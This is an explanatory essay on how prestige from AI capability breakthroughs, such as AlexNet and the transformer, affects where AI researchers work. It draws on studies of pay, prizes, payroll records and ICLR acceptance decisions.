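# How prestige from capability breakthroughs shapes where AI researchers go and what they work on

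## What prestige is in research, and how its pull can be told apart from pay

Prestige in research is the esteem that other researchers and the public give to a person, a result or an organisation. It differs from pay and from the computers and tools a laboratory can offer. In artificial intelligence (AI), much prestige comes from capability breakthroughs, which are widely noticed results in which an AI system does something no AI system had done before. The 2012 image-recognition result is a standard example. A breakthrough raises the standing of the people who made it and of the company or university behind them. It is harder to tell whether that standing draws other researchers to the same employer or the same kind of work, because a successful company usually also has more money and computers to offer.

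Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims mainly to keep them from causing serious harm. The two overlap. For example, a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably makes it both more useful and easier to control, and anyone counting researchers has to assign such work to one category or the other. Both kinds of research happen at universities and at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

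### Why the division of researchers matters

AI capabilities and safeguards can advance at different speeds. When the 2026 International AI Safety Report was released, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "remains a critical challenge", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Researchers work on both, and the time they spend on one is mostly unavailable for the other.

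In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) considered whether researchers who chase prestige would divide themselves sensibly between methods. In his example, a community of chemists wants the structure of a molecule and has two methods for finding it. Each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, then levels off. If every chemist picks the method with the better prospects, no one tries the other, even when a few people using it could have given the community a second chance at the answer.

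If the chemists instead care only about a prize for the discovery, each one's chance of winning is the chance that their method succeeds, divided by the number of people using it. Crowding lowers each chemist's chance, so some switch to the other method. If both methods have enough people to reach their maximum chances of success, *p*₁ and *p*₂, then out of *N* chemists the better method keeps *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂). With invented maximums of 0.6 and 0.3 and 90 chemists, 60 stay with the better method and 30 use the other, which is a better division for the community than high-minded motives produced.

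Researchers may also fail to spread across methods. Kitcher considered methods that get almost nowhere until a sizeable group works on them. In the invented case, suppose each method needs 18 people to reach its ceiling, with slow progress at first. When all 90 chemists use the better method, each has a 0.67% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched alone would have a 0.27% chance, so nobody does, even though three who switched together would have 0.74% each. Kitcher therefore saw some use in laboratory heads who can take their staff with them to another method.

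The model applies only in part to capabilities and safety research, because the two have different goals, whereas the model's researchers are all trying to find the structure of the same molecule. Its arithmetic still applies, but the result is less comforting when the prizes differ in size, because people then divide according to the size of the prize as well as the chance of winning it. If the two kinds of work offered equal chances of success, but capabilities research brought nine times the esteem, 81 out of 90 prize-seekers would choose it, however badly the world needed safety research.

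### How a breakthrough can move people

Prestige attracts researchers most directly through esteem. They want their peers' recognition and expect more of it in some places than in others. *The reward system of science*, an article on the sociologist Robert K. Merton, defines recognition broadly, to include material rewards as well as symbolic ones; prestige is only the symbolic part. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton argued that scientists give recognition unevenly, crediting a famous colleague more than an obscure one for the same contribution. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel's line about giving to those who already have.

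One of Merton's examples is a pair of papers that the population geneticist R. C. Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby wrote together and published back to back, each as senior author of one. Scientists cited Lewontin's paper about 525 times and Hubby's about 310 times, and Lewontin was better known among the geneticists who read them. The comparison is imperfect because one paper described a method and the other its results. Merton thought advantages accumulate for organisations as well as individuals, so a researcher might reasonably expect the same work to get more notice under a famous lab's name. But credit for a newcomer's joint work may go to the famous colleagues they came to join.

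A breakthrough also works as a signal, something visible from which employers infer ability they cannot observe. *Not All That Glitters is Gold* (Boudou, 2025) describes the difficulty that makes signals valuable: firms can see what a scientist has published, but when they hire they do not know how productive that scientist will be in industry, and the people who do best in universities may not do best in companies. An accepted conference paper is one such signal. Authorship of a breakthrough is a much stronger one, and it brings researchers offers from other employers. So while esteem draws outsiders to a successful lab, the signal can draw its best-known people away.

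Researchers also learn from a breakthrough which line of research is working. Someone who has struggled for years with one method may drop it because another has just solved a similar problem, and would do so even if nobody admired the inventors. This is a response to information rather than prestige, but the two look almost identical in a record of who changed topic and when.

### Four rival causes

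Pay is the obvious alternative to prestige as an explanation for where researchers go. Roach and Sauermann (2022), in *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?*, describe theories of sorting by ability, which predict that the most able workers choose established firms because those firms offer higher pay and more "complementary assets", the things that make a worker's skill more productive. By that reasoning, the best researchers would go to rich labs even if those labs were unknown.

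In AI, the most important assets are computing power and the tools built around it. Some experiments need more chips than a university department can buy. A researcher who wants to run these experiments will go to a company that has enough chips, and may find its fame a nuisance.

Researchers may join or leave a company depending on whether they agree with its aims, and they might accept lower pay to do so. For example, one researcher might join because the company promises to speed up medicine, while another leaves the same company because it seems careless about risk.

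Researchers may also leave a field because its prospects have declined. *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture materials by the economist Heidi Williams (2015), describes a case in mathematics that Borjas and Doran studied. After the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians moved abroad, many to the United States. American mathematicians in the fields where Soviet work had been strong then each published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than they otherwise would have, or 2.2 fewer between 1992 and 2008. That was a third of the average American mathematician's output. Unemployment among new mathematics doctorates also rose sharply over the same period. A mathematician in such a field would have had good reason to leave for other work, even if that work had no prestige.

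### A simple choice rule

Suppose a researcher gives each job a value *V*, in thousands of dollars a year:

*V* = *W* + *eE* + *rR* + *aA*

*W* is pay. *E*, *R* and *A* are scores from 0 to 10 for the esteem the job brings, the computing resources it offers and how far the researcher agrees with the employer's aims. The weights *e*, *r* and *a* are the amounts of pay the researcher would give up for one more point of each. She takes the job with the highest value. All the numbers in the example below are invented. She works at a university and has a standing offer from a company. The company then produces a breakthrough and uses new investment to raise its pay and buy more chips.

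| | Weight | University | Company before | Company after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay ($ thousand) | 1 | 150 | 220 | 260 |
| Esteem | 20 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Resources | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Aims | 15 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| **Value** | | **390** | **385** | **525** |

Before the breakthrough, the researcher stays at the university because its offer is worth 390 to her and the company's is worth 385. Afterwards, the company's offer is worth 140 more, with 80 of the increase coming from esteem, 40 from pay and 20 from computing, and she leaves. Esteem accounts for more than half of the increase, but she would have left without it, because the company's offer would still have been worth 445. How much prestige adds to an offer is therefore a separate question from whether she would have moved without it.

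The other causes fit the same rule. A signal raises *W* because it brings better offers. Information raises the esteem and results a researcher can expect at every employer that uses the new method, perhaps including the current one. Decline lowers the numbers in the university's column and leaves the company's unchanged.

A colleague with the same two options who cares nothing for esteem would value the university at 290 and the company at 325 even before any breakthrough, so he has already left for the company. The people who joined the company before the breakthrough therefore want different things from those who joined after it, though the company did nothing to cause the difference. Economists call this a selection effect, which is a difference between two groups that comes from who joined them rather than from what happened to them afterwards. A selection effect can be mistaken for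 the influence of the workplace, or the reverse. If a famous lab's researchers publish better papers than everyone else, the lab may have made them better, or it may have hired people who were already better.

Each cause leaves somewhat different traces in the record of who moves, when and to where.

| Cause | Who moves | When | Where to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esteem | People who value recognition, some of them at a cut in pay | Soon after the result becomes public, even if offers have not risen | The lab that gets the credit, ahead of equally rich rivals |
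| Signal | The authors of the result, more than their colleagues | Once employers know who did the work | Whoever bids, often away from the successful lab |
| Information | Anyone whose skills suit the method | As others learn to reproduce it | Any place that uses the method; many change topic and keep their jobs |
| Pay | People with rival offers who weigh money heavily | When offers rise | The highest payer, famous or not |
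| Computing and tools | People whose work needs large experiments | When the machines become available | The best-equipped employer, famous or not |
| Aims | People who share, or reject, a company's purpose | When its aims or conduct change | An employer with aims closer to their own |
| Decline | People in the shrinking field | When its jobs, grants or open problems run short, breakthrough or no breakthrough | Many different destinations |

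A famous company that pays well and owns the most chips fits several rows at once, so we can't tell from its hiring figures alone which row explains them. Cases where the rows predict different outcomes are informative, such as when someone takes a pay cut to join a lab that is making headlines, or when a rich but obscure rival cannot fill its posts.

### Several offers to the same scientist

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) estimates the monetary value of something close to prestige. Many scientists receive more than one job offer before accepting one. Stern compared the offers each person received, so differences in ability between people did not affect the comparison.

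Stern had two reasons in mind for a firm to let its scientists behave like academics, with freedom to publish and some say over their projects. They may enjoy it, in which case they should accept less money. Or it may make the firm more productive, in which case the firm can share the proceeds and pay them more. In a lightly simplified notation, the model that Williams sets out gives the wage as

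*w* = *γβ*₀ + *γ*(*φβ* − *α*)*S*

Here *γ* is the scientist's ability, and *β*₀ is the value of a unit of ability to any firm. *S* is 1 if the firm takes part in open science and 0 if it does not. *β* is the extra value that open science adds, *φ* is the share of that value the scientist wins in bargaining, and *α* is the value of open science to the scientist. If *α* is larger than *φβ*, firms that take part in open science pay less.

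Stern collected the data by surveying biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral post at a leading medical centre or university. The main sample has 164 job offers made to 66 people. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the scientist could continue their existing research.

When Stern pooled the offers across people, jobs with more science paid very slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. When he compared the offers each person received, the science-oriented ones paid less. The estimated difference was −0.19 in log salary, which Williams reads as a discount of about 20% (the exact conversion gives 17%). The pattern held among non-academic jobs alone, so it is not just a result of universities paying less than companies.

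The flip is a selection effect. More able scientists earn higher salaries and also get more freedom, partly because they value it more, so their high pay hid the discount in the pooled data. Selection also explains part of the gap between academic and industrial salaries. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) estimates that gap at 28% before adjusting for self-selection and personal characteristics and 13% after, so differences between the people in the two sectors account for more than half of it.

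Stern's discount is good evidence that some scientists accept lower pay in exchange for something else, but weaker evidence that they do so for esteem. As Williams points out, the young biologists may have been building up publications as a signal to get better-paid jobs later. Freedom to choose a project is also pleasant in itself, even if it brings no esteem. The method assumes that science-minded employers did not differ from others in other ways that Stern failed to record. The sample is small and comes from one field. Because the study covers a standing feature of jobs, and none of these employers had just made headlines, it doesn't show what happens when one employer's prestige suddenly jumps.

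An average can also hide large differences in how much researchers value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed over 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to enter the job market. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing, and they also wanted higher salaries in jobs that allowed it. In the choice rule, *e* therefore varies enormously between people. If it tends to be high among the ablest, a prestigious lab could gain a great deal of talent from a small number of moves.

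In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach tried to separate the motives that Stern could not. They asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need from firms that allowed publication and from firms that restricted it, with the rest of the job held constant. Those who valued papers mainly for their job prospects asked for less extra pay to stop publishing than those who wanted to advance knowledge. That makes sense, since higher pay now can make up for lower pay later but not for a lost contribution to science. Sauermann and Roach also suggest a test that needs no questionnaire. People who accept lower pay so they can signal their ability to employers should later demand a rise or leave, while those who care about open science for its own sake should be content to stay. The survey records what people say they would accept, and they may behave differently when facing a real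 contract.

### Research topics after a prize

Prizes offer a different kind of evidence because they confer prestige on a known date. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) linked 405 scientific prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 research topics in 19 disciplines. A topic counted as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it. For each prizewinning topic, they found five topics in the same discipline that had won no prize but had grown in the same way over the ten years before the award. They matched topics on six measures, including the numbers of papers, citations, newcomers and highly cited scientists. They then compared the prizewinning topics with their matches in the years after the award.

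The two groups began to diverge the year after the prize. Ten years on, the prizewinning topics were ahead on every measure:

| Measure, ten years after the prize | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Scientists continuing in the topic | 55% |
| Scientists new to the topic | 37% |
| Star scientists (the most cited 5% of the discipline) | 47% |

About 46% of the newcomers were publishing for the first time, so prizes seem to be associated with the choices of people starting their careers as well as those of established stars. Of the prizewinning topics, 60% outgrew their matched topics, which means a few runaway successes do not explain the averages. This growth was not a given, because some scholars had argued that people take a prize as a sign that the best work on a topic is over, and winners themselves tend to move on to something new.

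Jin and colleagues could also trace grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 2,853 of the topics. Before the prize, these topics had no more NIH funding than their matches, and afterwards their funding stayed flat while the topics grew. That counts against one version of the resources explanation, though only for one funder. The study has no information on the salaries newcomers earned or were offered.

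The paper describes the link between prizes and growth as non-causal. A well-informed committee might pick topics that are already about to take off, based on conversations at conferences or unpublished results that none of the six measures would capture. Those topics would then have grown without the prize.

Even if the prizes did cause the growth, esteem may not have been the reason. When a prize honours old work, specialists have known about it for years, so growth that starts only after the ceremony looks more like a response to recognition than to scientific news. But Jin and colleagues note that most prizes go to contemporary work, and the growth was largest where the winner had taken up the topic recently. Those are the prizes for which the effects of news and recognition are hardest to separate. Separating them is harder still for an AI breakthrough, because the result, the publicity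 and often the investment arrive within a few months.

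## The 2012 image-recognition breakthrough and the move from universities to companies

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won a contest for programs that recognise objects in photographs. Within a year all three had agreed to work for Google. The contest used ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled images on which research groups could test their programs. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, call the result a turning point because the winning program, AlexNet, had a much lower error rate than earlier methods.

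AlexNet was a neural network, a mathematical system loosely modelled on the brain's network of neurons. It learned to recognise objects from examples, whereas older programs followed rules that people had written. The idea dated from the 1950s, but neural networks needed large datasets and fast chips to work well. Both were available by 2012, but most researchers had given up on the idea by then. According to *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021), people who still worked on neural networks often avoided the term in papers they sent to journals, and Hinton's university refused for years to hire a second professor to work with him. AlexNet changed the standing of neural networks in general, as well as that of the researchers who built it.

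### The sale to Google

Days after the AlexNet paper appeared, Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu, emailed Hinton, and a Baidu vice president offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to work there for a few years. Other companies were calling too. The three thought a big company would pay far more for a start-up than for three new employees, so they founded DNNresearch, which had no products and no plans to make any. They auctioned it by email from a hotel room during a conference in December 2012.

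Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which was then a two-year-old London start-up, bid. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out, and Microsoft left the bidding for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton ended the auction and chose Google.

The companies competed to hire Hinton and his students, which is consistent with the paper serving as a signal of ability. Hinton's choice of Google is harder to explain. Metz reports that he cared more about finding the right home for his research than about getting the highest price, and that the Google bidders thought he was joking when he stopped the auction. How much money he gave up is unknown, because Baidu might not have bid again. Hinton also had a bad back and could not travel to China, which put Baidu at a disadvantage unrelated to its money or reputation.

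Google's attraction for Hinton seems to have been mostly practical. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had offered Hinton the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's (*Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?*, 2014). Hinton could also keep his university work. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) reported that he planned to divide his time between the university and Google, which had recently given his group $600,000. In a post quoted in AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), Hinton wrote that he was "betting on Google's team to be the epicenter of future breakthroughs". He may have expected acclaim there, but he may equally have expected the research to go well. He was already more distinguished in neural networks than any company that bid for him,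 so Google probably gained more prestige from the deal than he did.

Facebook also hired Yann LeCun of New York University, another pioneer of neural networks, to run its AI group, and in January 2014 Google reportedly paid over $400 million for DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio estimated that there were only about 50 experts in deep learning (the use of large neural networks) in the world, and that DeepMind employed about a dozen of them. The head of Microsoft's research division said such experts commanded seven-figure salaries. Norvig credited Google's recruiting success to its computing resources and the number of staff it could offer.

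Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal. "I just didn't think earning 10 times more will make me happier," he told MIT Technology Review, adding that a university let him choose his topics and work on long-term goals. Some academics also disliked what earned people status in industry. Alex Rubinsteyn, a bioinformatics researcher, complained that status in academia came from research merit, but in Silicon Valley it came from running a company or being rich. For people who felt that way, joining a company might have meant giving up esteem for money and computers.

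### Payroll records for 42,000 researchers

Akcigit and colleagues linked academic papers to US payroll records to measure how many researchers moved besides a few celebrated hires. Many earlier studies inferred researchers' employers from the institutions named on their papers, so they lost track of people who joined a company and stopped publishing. Payroll records still cover these people, and they also include earnings.

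The team started with Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers. For each author, they searched Census Bureau records for people with a matching name who lived within 50 miles of the institution named on the paper. They separately matched the institution to an employer in the Bureau's register of businesses. When several people matched the name, they looked for one who had worked for that employer within two years of the paper's publication. They matched 63% of author-paper pairs and at least one author on 81% of the papers.

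The study counted someone as an AI researcher if they published most in AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision, data science or mathematical optimisation. This gave a sample of 42,000 people between 2001 and 2021. "Industry" means every employer outside higher education, so a researcher at a hospital or a bank counts the same as one at Google.

| | Around 2001 | Around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
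| Industry's share of AI researchers | 48% | 68% |
| Industry's share of AI papers | 27% | 32% |
| Industry's share of AI patents | 86% | 95% |
| Top 1% pay in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 1% pay in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Researchers under 40 leaving universities each year | 3.1% | 6.6% |

The 68% share is for 2019, and the later pay and departure figures are for 2021. Pay is in 2015 dollars. "Top 1% pay" is roughly the minimum a researcher needed to earn to be in the top 1%. The gap between industry and universities at this level grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, a fivefold increase. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by only 75%. The industry figure probably understates pay, because payroll records include stock options only after employees exercise them.

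The pay needed to enter the top 10% rose from $236,300 to $517,300 in industry, but only from $183,500 to $185,700 in universities. Average pay for AI researchers in universities fell by 22% after inflation. Akcigit and colleagues attribute some of this to the field's growth, which brought in more doctoral students and part-time teachers on low pay. An individual professor may therefore have lost much less than 22%, or nothing.

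Most of the researchers who left universities were young. In 2021, people under 40 left at six times the rate of older colleagues. Over the two decades, the median age of AI researchers fell from 39 to 37 in industry but stayed at 42 in universities. The share of industry's AI researchers born in the United States fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021, mostly because the shares born in China and India rose. Women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in universities, but only from 19% to 23% in industry.

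Departures to large, established firms accelerated after 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer. Most of today's language models use this neural-network design, which keeps improving as developers give it more data and computing power. The share of young university researchers leaving each year for firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees rose from about 2% in the early part of the data to 2.6% by about 2017. It then rose to 3.8%, while the share leaving for all other firms, including start-ups, stayed at 2.6%.

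The age limit makes this result harder to interpret. Google, founded in 1998, would have become an established firm under this definition only in 2018. Its recruits would then have moved from one category to the other a year after the transformer paper, even if researchers' choices had not changed. This reclassification alone does not explain the result, because it should also have lowered the rate for other firms, which did not fall. Facebook, founded in 2004, was too young to count as established throughout the data.

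Like Hinton, some researchers worked for a university and a company at the same time. The share of university AI researchers who also had a job in industry rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, while the share among scientists in general hardly changed. The true shares are probably higher, because the payroll records behind these figures leave out most consulting income.

### Research after the move

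To find out how moving to industry affects a researcher's work, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left a university for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. They followed both groups from three years before the move to three years after. People who change jobs may be unusually restless or sought after, and comparing two groups of movers removes the effect of traits they share.

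By the third year, researchers who had moved to industry were publishing 65% fewer papers relative to the university movers, and their chance of publishing anything in a given year was 30 percentage points lower. They were also producing 530% more patents, a large percentage because they had started with so few. Before moving, they averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the estimates imply about 1.4 fewer papers and a third of a patent more each year. A separate study of authors at computer-science conferences also found that people published less after moving to top firms.

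Earnings rose by 63% relative to the university movers, compared with 23% for scientists in all fields who made the same kind of move. Few of these people can have taken a cut from their university salaries for the sake of prestige. They might still have turned down higher pay at less famous companies, as Hinton may have done. Payroll records include only the jobs people took, so they can't be used to compare several offers to the same person, as Scott Stern did with biologists.

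Before they moved, the researchers who chose industry had been publishing 2.09 papers a year, compared with 3.39 for the university movers, and earning about 37% less. The method accounts for a constant gap of this kind, and the difference in output had not been growing before the moves. But the method cannot account for researchers' plans. Some may take company jobs because they have already decided to give up academic research, in which case some of the fall in papers would be a selection effect. Others may be doing as much research as before but keeping it secret.

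In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) found that the academics most likely to leave for companies were early in their careers, highly cited, trained or employed at elite universities, and working on deep learning. The causes set out earlier could explain all of these traits. Companies can see citations and a famous university's name, so both work as signals. Deep learning needs more computing power than most other kinds of AI research, so its researchers have more to gain from a rich company's computers. The data contain no salaries, so Jurowetzki and colleagues could not tell whether these people left for better research conditions or because they had received the largest offers.

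After researchers moved to companies, their citation rank at first rose and then slowly declined. The rise may reflect Merton's Matthew effect, with other scientists paying more attention to the same work once it carries Google's name. Larger experiments could also explain it, as could the timing of the hire, because companies tend to approach people who have just written something important and whose citations are still climbing. If timing explains the rise, the later decline might be a return to the researcher's usual level, although publishing less would have a similar effect.

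*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a follow-up by Jurowetzki and three co-authors that used a different database, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to companies. Someone who joined a famous company to do more original research would hope for the opposite. This does not mean that companies' research is worse than universities'. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), by Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, compared teams made up of academics, industry researchers or both, and found that no type of team did best on both novelty and impact.

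### Whether the breakthroughs caused the moves

Akcigit and colleagues describe two turning points in the careers and earnings of AI researchers, which they say coincided with AlexNet and the transformer. They do not claim that the breakthroughs caused the changes. They attribute the rise in pay to data, chips and better algorithms, which together made AI research more productive, so companies invested more and competed for the few people who could do it. This explanation does not require prestige, since a company could have raised its offers after AlexNet simply because it had learned that neural networks worked.

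The move to industry also began well before 2012. Nearly half of AI researchers already worked outside universities in 2001, when neural networks were out of fashion. The study's counts for successive five-year periods give a rough measure of the pace. Industry's share was about 48% in the period labelled 2000, 53% in 2005, 59% in 2010, 65% in 2015 and 65% in 2020. These figures count people twice if they worked in both sectors during a period, which may be why the last is slightly below the 68% measured for 2019. Still, the share rose no faster after AlexNet than before it. The number of these researchers at universities also grew, from about 3,800 in the earliest period to 12,000 in the latest, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500.

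Departures by young researchers followed a similar course. The yearly rate rose from 3.1% in 2001 to 4.4% in 2010, and then to 6.6% in 2021. It grew by 42% in the first nine years and 50% in the next eleven, or just under 4% a year in both periods. The 2010 rate was still low because companies had cut hiring during the 2008 financial crisis, so some of the later rise was recovery.

Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, studied a different group of people and also found that the move to companies began before 2012. The team, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, identified about 2,000 of the world's most cited AI scientists and traced some 22,000 of their former students and postdoctoral researchers who went on to work in the United States. The share employed in universities peaked around 2010 and then declined. Among those in industry,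 the share working for the largest technology companies began climbing steeply around 2005 and rose from about 10% in 2010 to 20.9% in 2023.

After 2012, top pay changed much more abruptly than the number of researchers moving from universities to companies. The pay needed to enter industry's top 1% had more than tripled by 2021, with the sharp rise beginning in the early 2010s. Breakthroughs may therefore have greatly increased what companies would pay for a few researchers without much changing how many moved overall. They may also have changed which researchers left. Akcigit and colleagues count data scientists and optimisation specialists as AI researchers, so a rush of deep-learning experts out of universities might not show up in their average.

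Computing power could explain the growth of large firms after 2017 at least as well as prestige. Transformers gave an advantage to companies with huge amounts of data and many chips, and those companies could also pay the most. If prestige had been the main attraction, Google should have gained more than other rich companies, because its researchers had published the transformer paper. The results group all large, established firms together, so they cannot show whether it did. These firms may also have wanted researchers for reasons unrelated to the researchers' preferences. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, which criticises the theory, the economists Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that dominant companies sometimes hire leading AI researchers mainly to keep them from rivals.

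Baviskar and colleagues do not separate these causes. They studied how elite graduates affect the companies that hire them, and estimate that doubling a firm's number of such graduates is associated with 6–13% more output from the same capital and labour. This helps explain why companies pay so much, but not why researchers accept. They also propose, but do not test, one way prestige could build on itself. Firms known for employing elite researchers may gain a reputation that attracts more of them and may outlast the people who created it.

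They also suggest that future studies of company performance could use sudden breakthroughs in particular subfields as natural experiments. The same approach could be used to study researchers' careers. AlexNet was a computer vision result, so if it drew people out of universities, departures among vision specialists should have risen soon after 2012, before departures among language researchers. That pattern would rule out a general drift towards industry as the explanation. It would not isolate the effect of prestige, because companies would have raised their offers to vision specialists at the same time. Separating the two would require knowing what each person turned down as well as what they accepted. The payroll data also end in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI research far more public attention than AlexNet had.

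## What one accepted conference paper does to a career

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals. A paper at a leading AI conference is one of the first marks of prestige a young researcher can earn, and acceptance depends partly on luck. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used that luck to estimate how much an accepted paper changes where its authors work. Their study comes closer to an experiment on prestige than any other study of AI careers.

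Researchers used online professional profiles to collect the job histories of about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Three years after finishing their doctorates, 5% of the 2005 graduates worked for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft, compared with 11% of the 2020 graduates. The share in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent university post, fell from 26% to 15% between the two groups.

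Each AI paper published before graduation was associated with a 0.5 percentage point increase in the chance of a first job at one of the six companies, or about 7% of the average chance. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with university jobs instead. This doesn't prove that papers get people hired, because someone who already wants to work at Google may write AI papers for that reason, and an able researcher would probably publish more and get better offers anyway.

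### A conference that publishes its rejections

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the three most influential AI conferences. Since 2017 it has published every submission, accepted or not, with the referees' scores, their comments and the final decision. Few major conferences publish these records, which outside researchers need to identify people whose papers were narrowly rejected.

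Three or four referees score each paper from 1 to 10 without seeing the authors' names. A score of 6 means the paper is marginally good enough. An editor then decides whether to accept it. Editors accepted over 80% of papers with an average score above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers in between, the outcome depended on the editor.

NeurIPS, another leading conference, measured the role of luck in 2014 by having some papers reviewed twice. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, the second group of reviewers rejected about 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, tracked the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected that year. Referees' scores only weakly predicted how many citations these papers later received, and the most cited one had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. *What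 Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) likewise found many highly cited papers among those that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2019.

### Comparing accepted and rejected authors

Miserocchi and colleagues studied people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, excluding anyone who worked for one of the six top firms the year before the conference. They describe a sample of about 18,000 people, roughly a third of whom had their paper accepted. But they estimate job moves from 50,994 yearly records, nine per person, which works out to only about 5,700 people.

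The two groups differed from the start. The most common referee score was about 6.3 for an accepted author's paper and 4.0 for a rejected author's. The study therefore uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed instead of where each ended up. A constant gap between the groups cancels out, and so does anything that affects both equally, such as a hiring boom. The method assumes that the two groups' careers would have followed parallel paths if neither group had gotten a paper accepted.

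Suppose 1,000 authors have a paper accepted and another 1,000 have one rejected. Referees gave high scores to 800 authors in the first group but only 200 in the second. These figures are invented.

| Group | Authors | At a top firm before | At a top firm after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,000 | 2% | 11% | 9 points |
| Rejected, high scores | 200 | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| Rejected, low scores | 800 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |

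The share of rejected authors at top firms rises by 2 points on average, compared with 9 points for accepted authors, so the simple difference-in-differences estimate is 7 points. This estimate is too high because most rejected authors wrote weaker papers and had worse prospects anyway.

Reweighting makes the rejected group resemble the accepted one. Each rejected author gets a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of acceptance for someone like them. Here *p* is 0.8 for high scorers and 0.2 for low scorers, so each rejected high scorer counts as four people and each rejected low scorer as a quarter of a person. The weighted group has the equivalent of 800 high scorers and 200 low scorers, matching the accepted group. Its average rise becomes 5 points, and the estimate falls to 4.

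The real study balanced the groups on many characteristics, including the most common and lowest referee scores, the number of co-authors, age, gender, education, earlier publications and jobs over the previous three years. It could not balance them on traits missing from the records, such as ambition. Accepted papers also still had a slightly higher average score, 6.5 against 6.2.

### Where the accepted authors went

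Without reweighting, the share of accepted authors at top firms rose by 2.4 percentage points more than the share of rejected authors, a 54% larger increase. With reweighting, the gap was about 3 points one year after the conference and 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years.

Reweighting shrank the estimate in the invented example but raised it in the study. This is probably partly because more of the accepted authors had worked for a top firm some years earlier and then left. That raised their "before" figure and made their later rise look smaller until the reweighting took job history into account. Reweighting also made the estimates less precise, because a few rejected authors with good scores counted for a lot. The average reweighted effect over the three years was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 7. Miserocchi and colleagues found effects of about the same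 size when they instead paired 1,263 accepted authors with similar rejected ones.

An accepted paper helped students and postdoctoral researchers most, raising their chance of working for a top firm by 4.3 percentage points after one year and 9.4 points after three. For people in more established university jobs, the effect was about 2 points. For people at other companies, it reached 5 points after three years, but this estimate was much less certain.

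Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth, and many hold recruiting events there. Among students and postdocs, an accepted paper raised the chance of working for one of that year's sponsors within three years by 10 percentage points. Most of this increase came from the same moves to the six top firms, which sponsor the conference almost every year. Moves to smaller sponsors rose by only about 1 percentage point, within a year of the conference. Moves to companies that sponsored ICLR the year before or after showed no comparable rise, so meeting recruiters in person seems to have helped a little.

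Among students and postdocs, the lasting rise in moves to top firms came from men. An accepted paper made women 2.8 percentage points more likely to work for a top firm in the same year, but the effect then disappeared. Women also became 4 points more likely to have a tenure-track job in the year of the conference, and 7 points more likely over the next two years, while men became no more likely to have one. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may explain this. The group included only 728 women, so the yearly estimates for them are imprecise.

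### Employers and the signal

Recruiters could also have read the rejected papers and their referees' scores. Yet top firms hired more of the authors whose papers were accepted, even after the study adjusted the two groups to have similar scores. The most likely explanation is that employers treat acceptance as a signal of ability. Amazon and Google list publication records among their preferred qualifications for research scientists. The signal should matter most for students, because employers know least about them.

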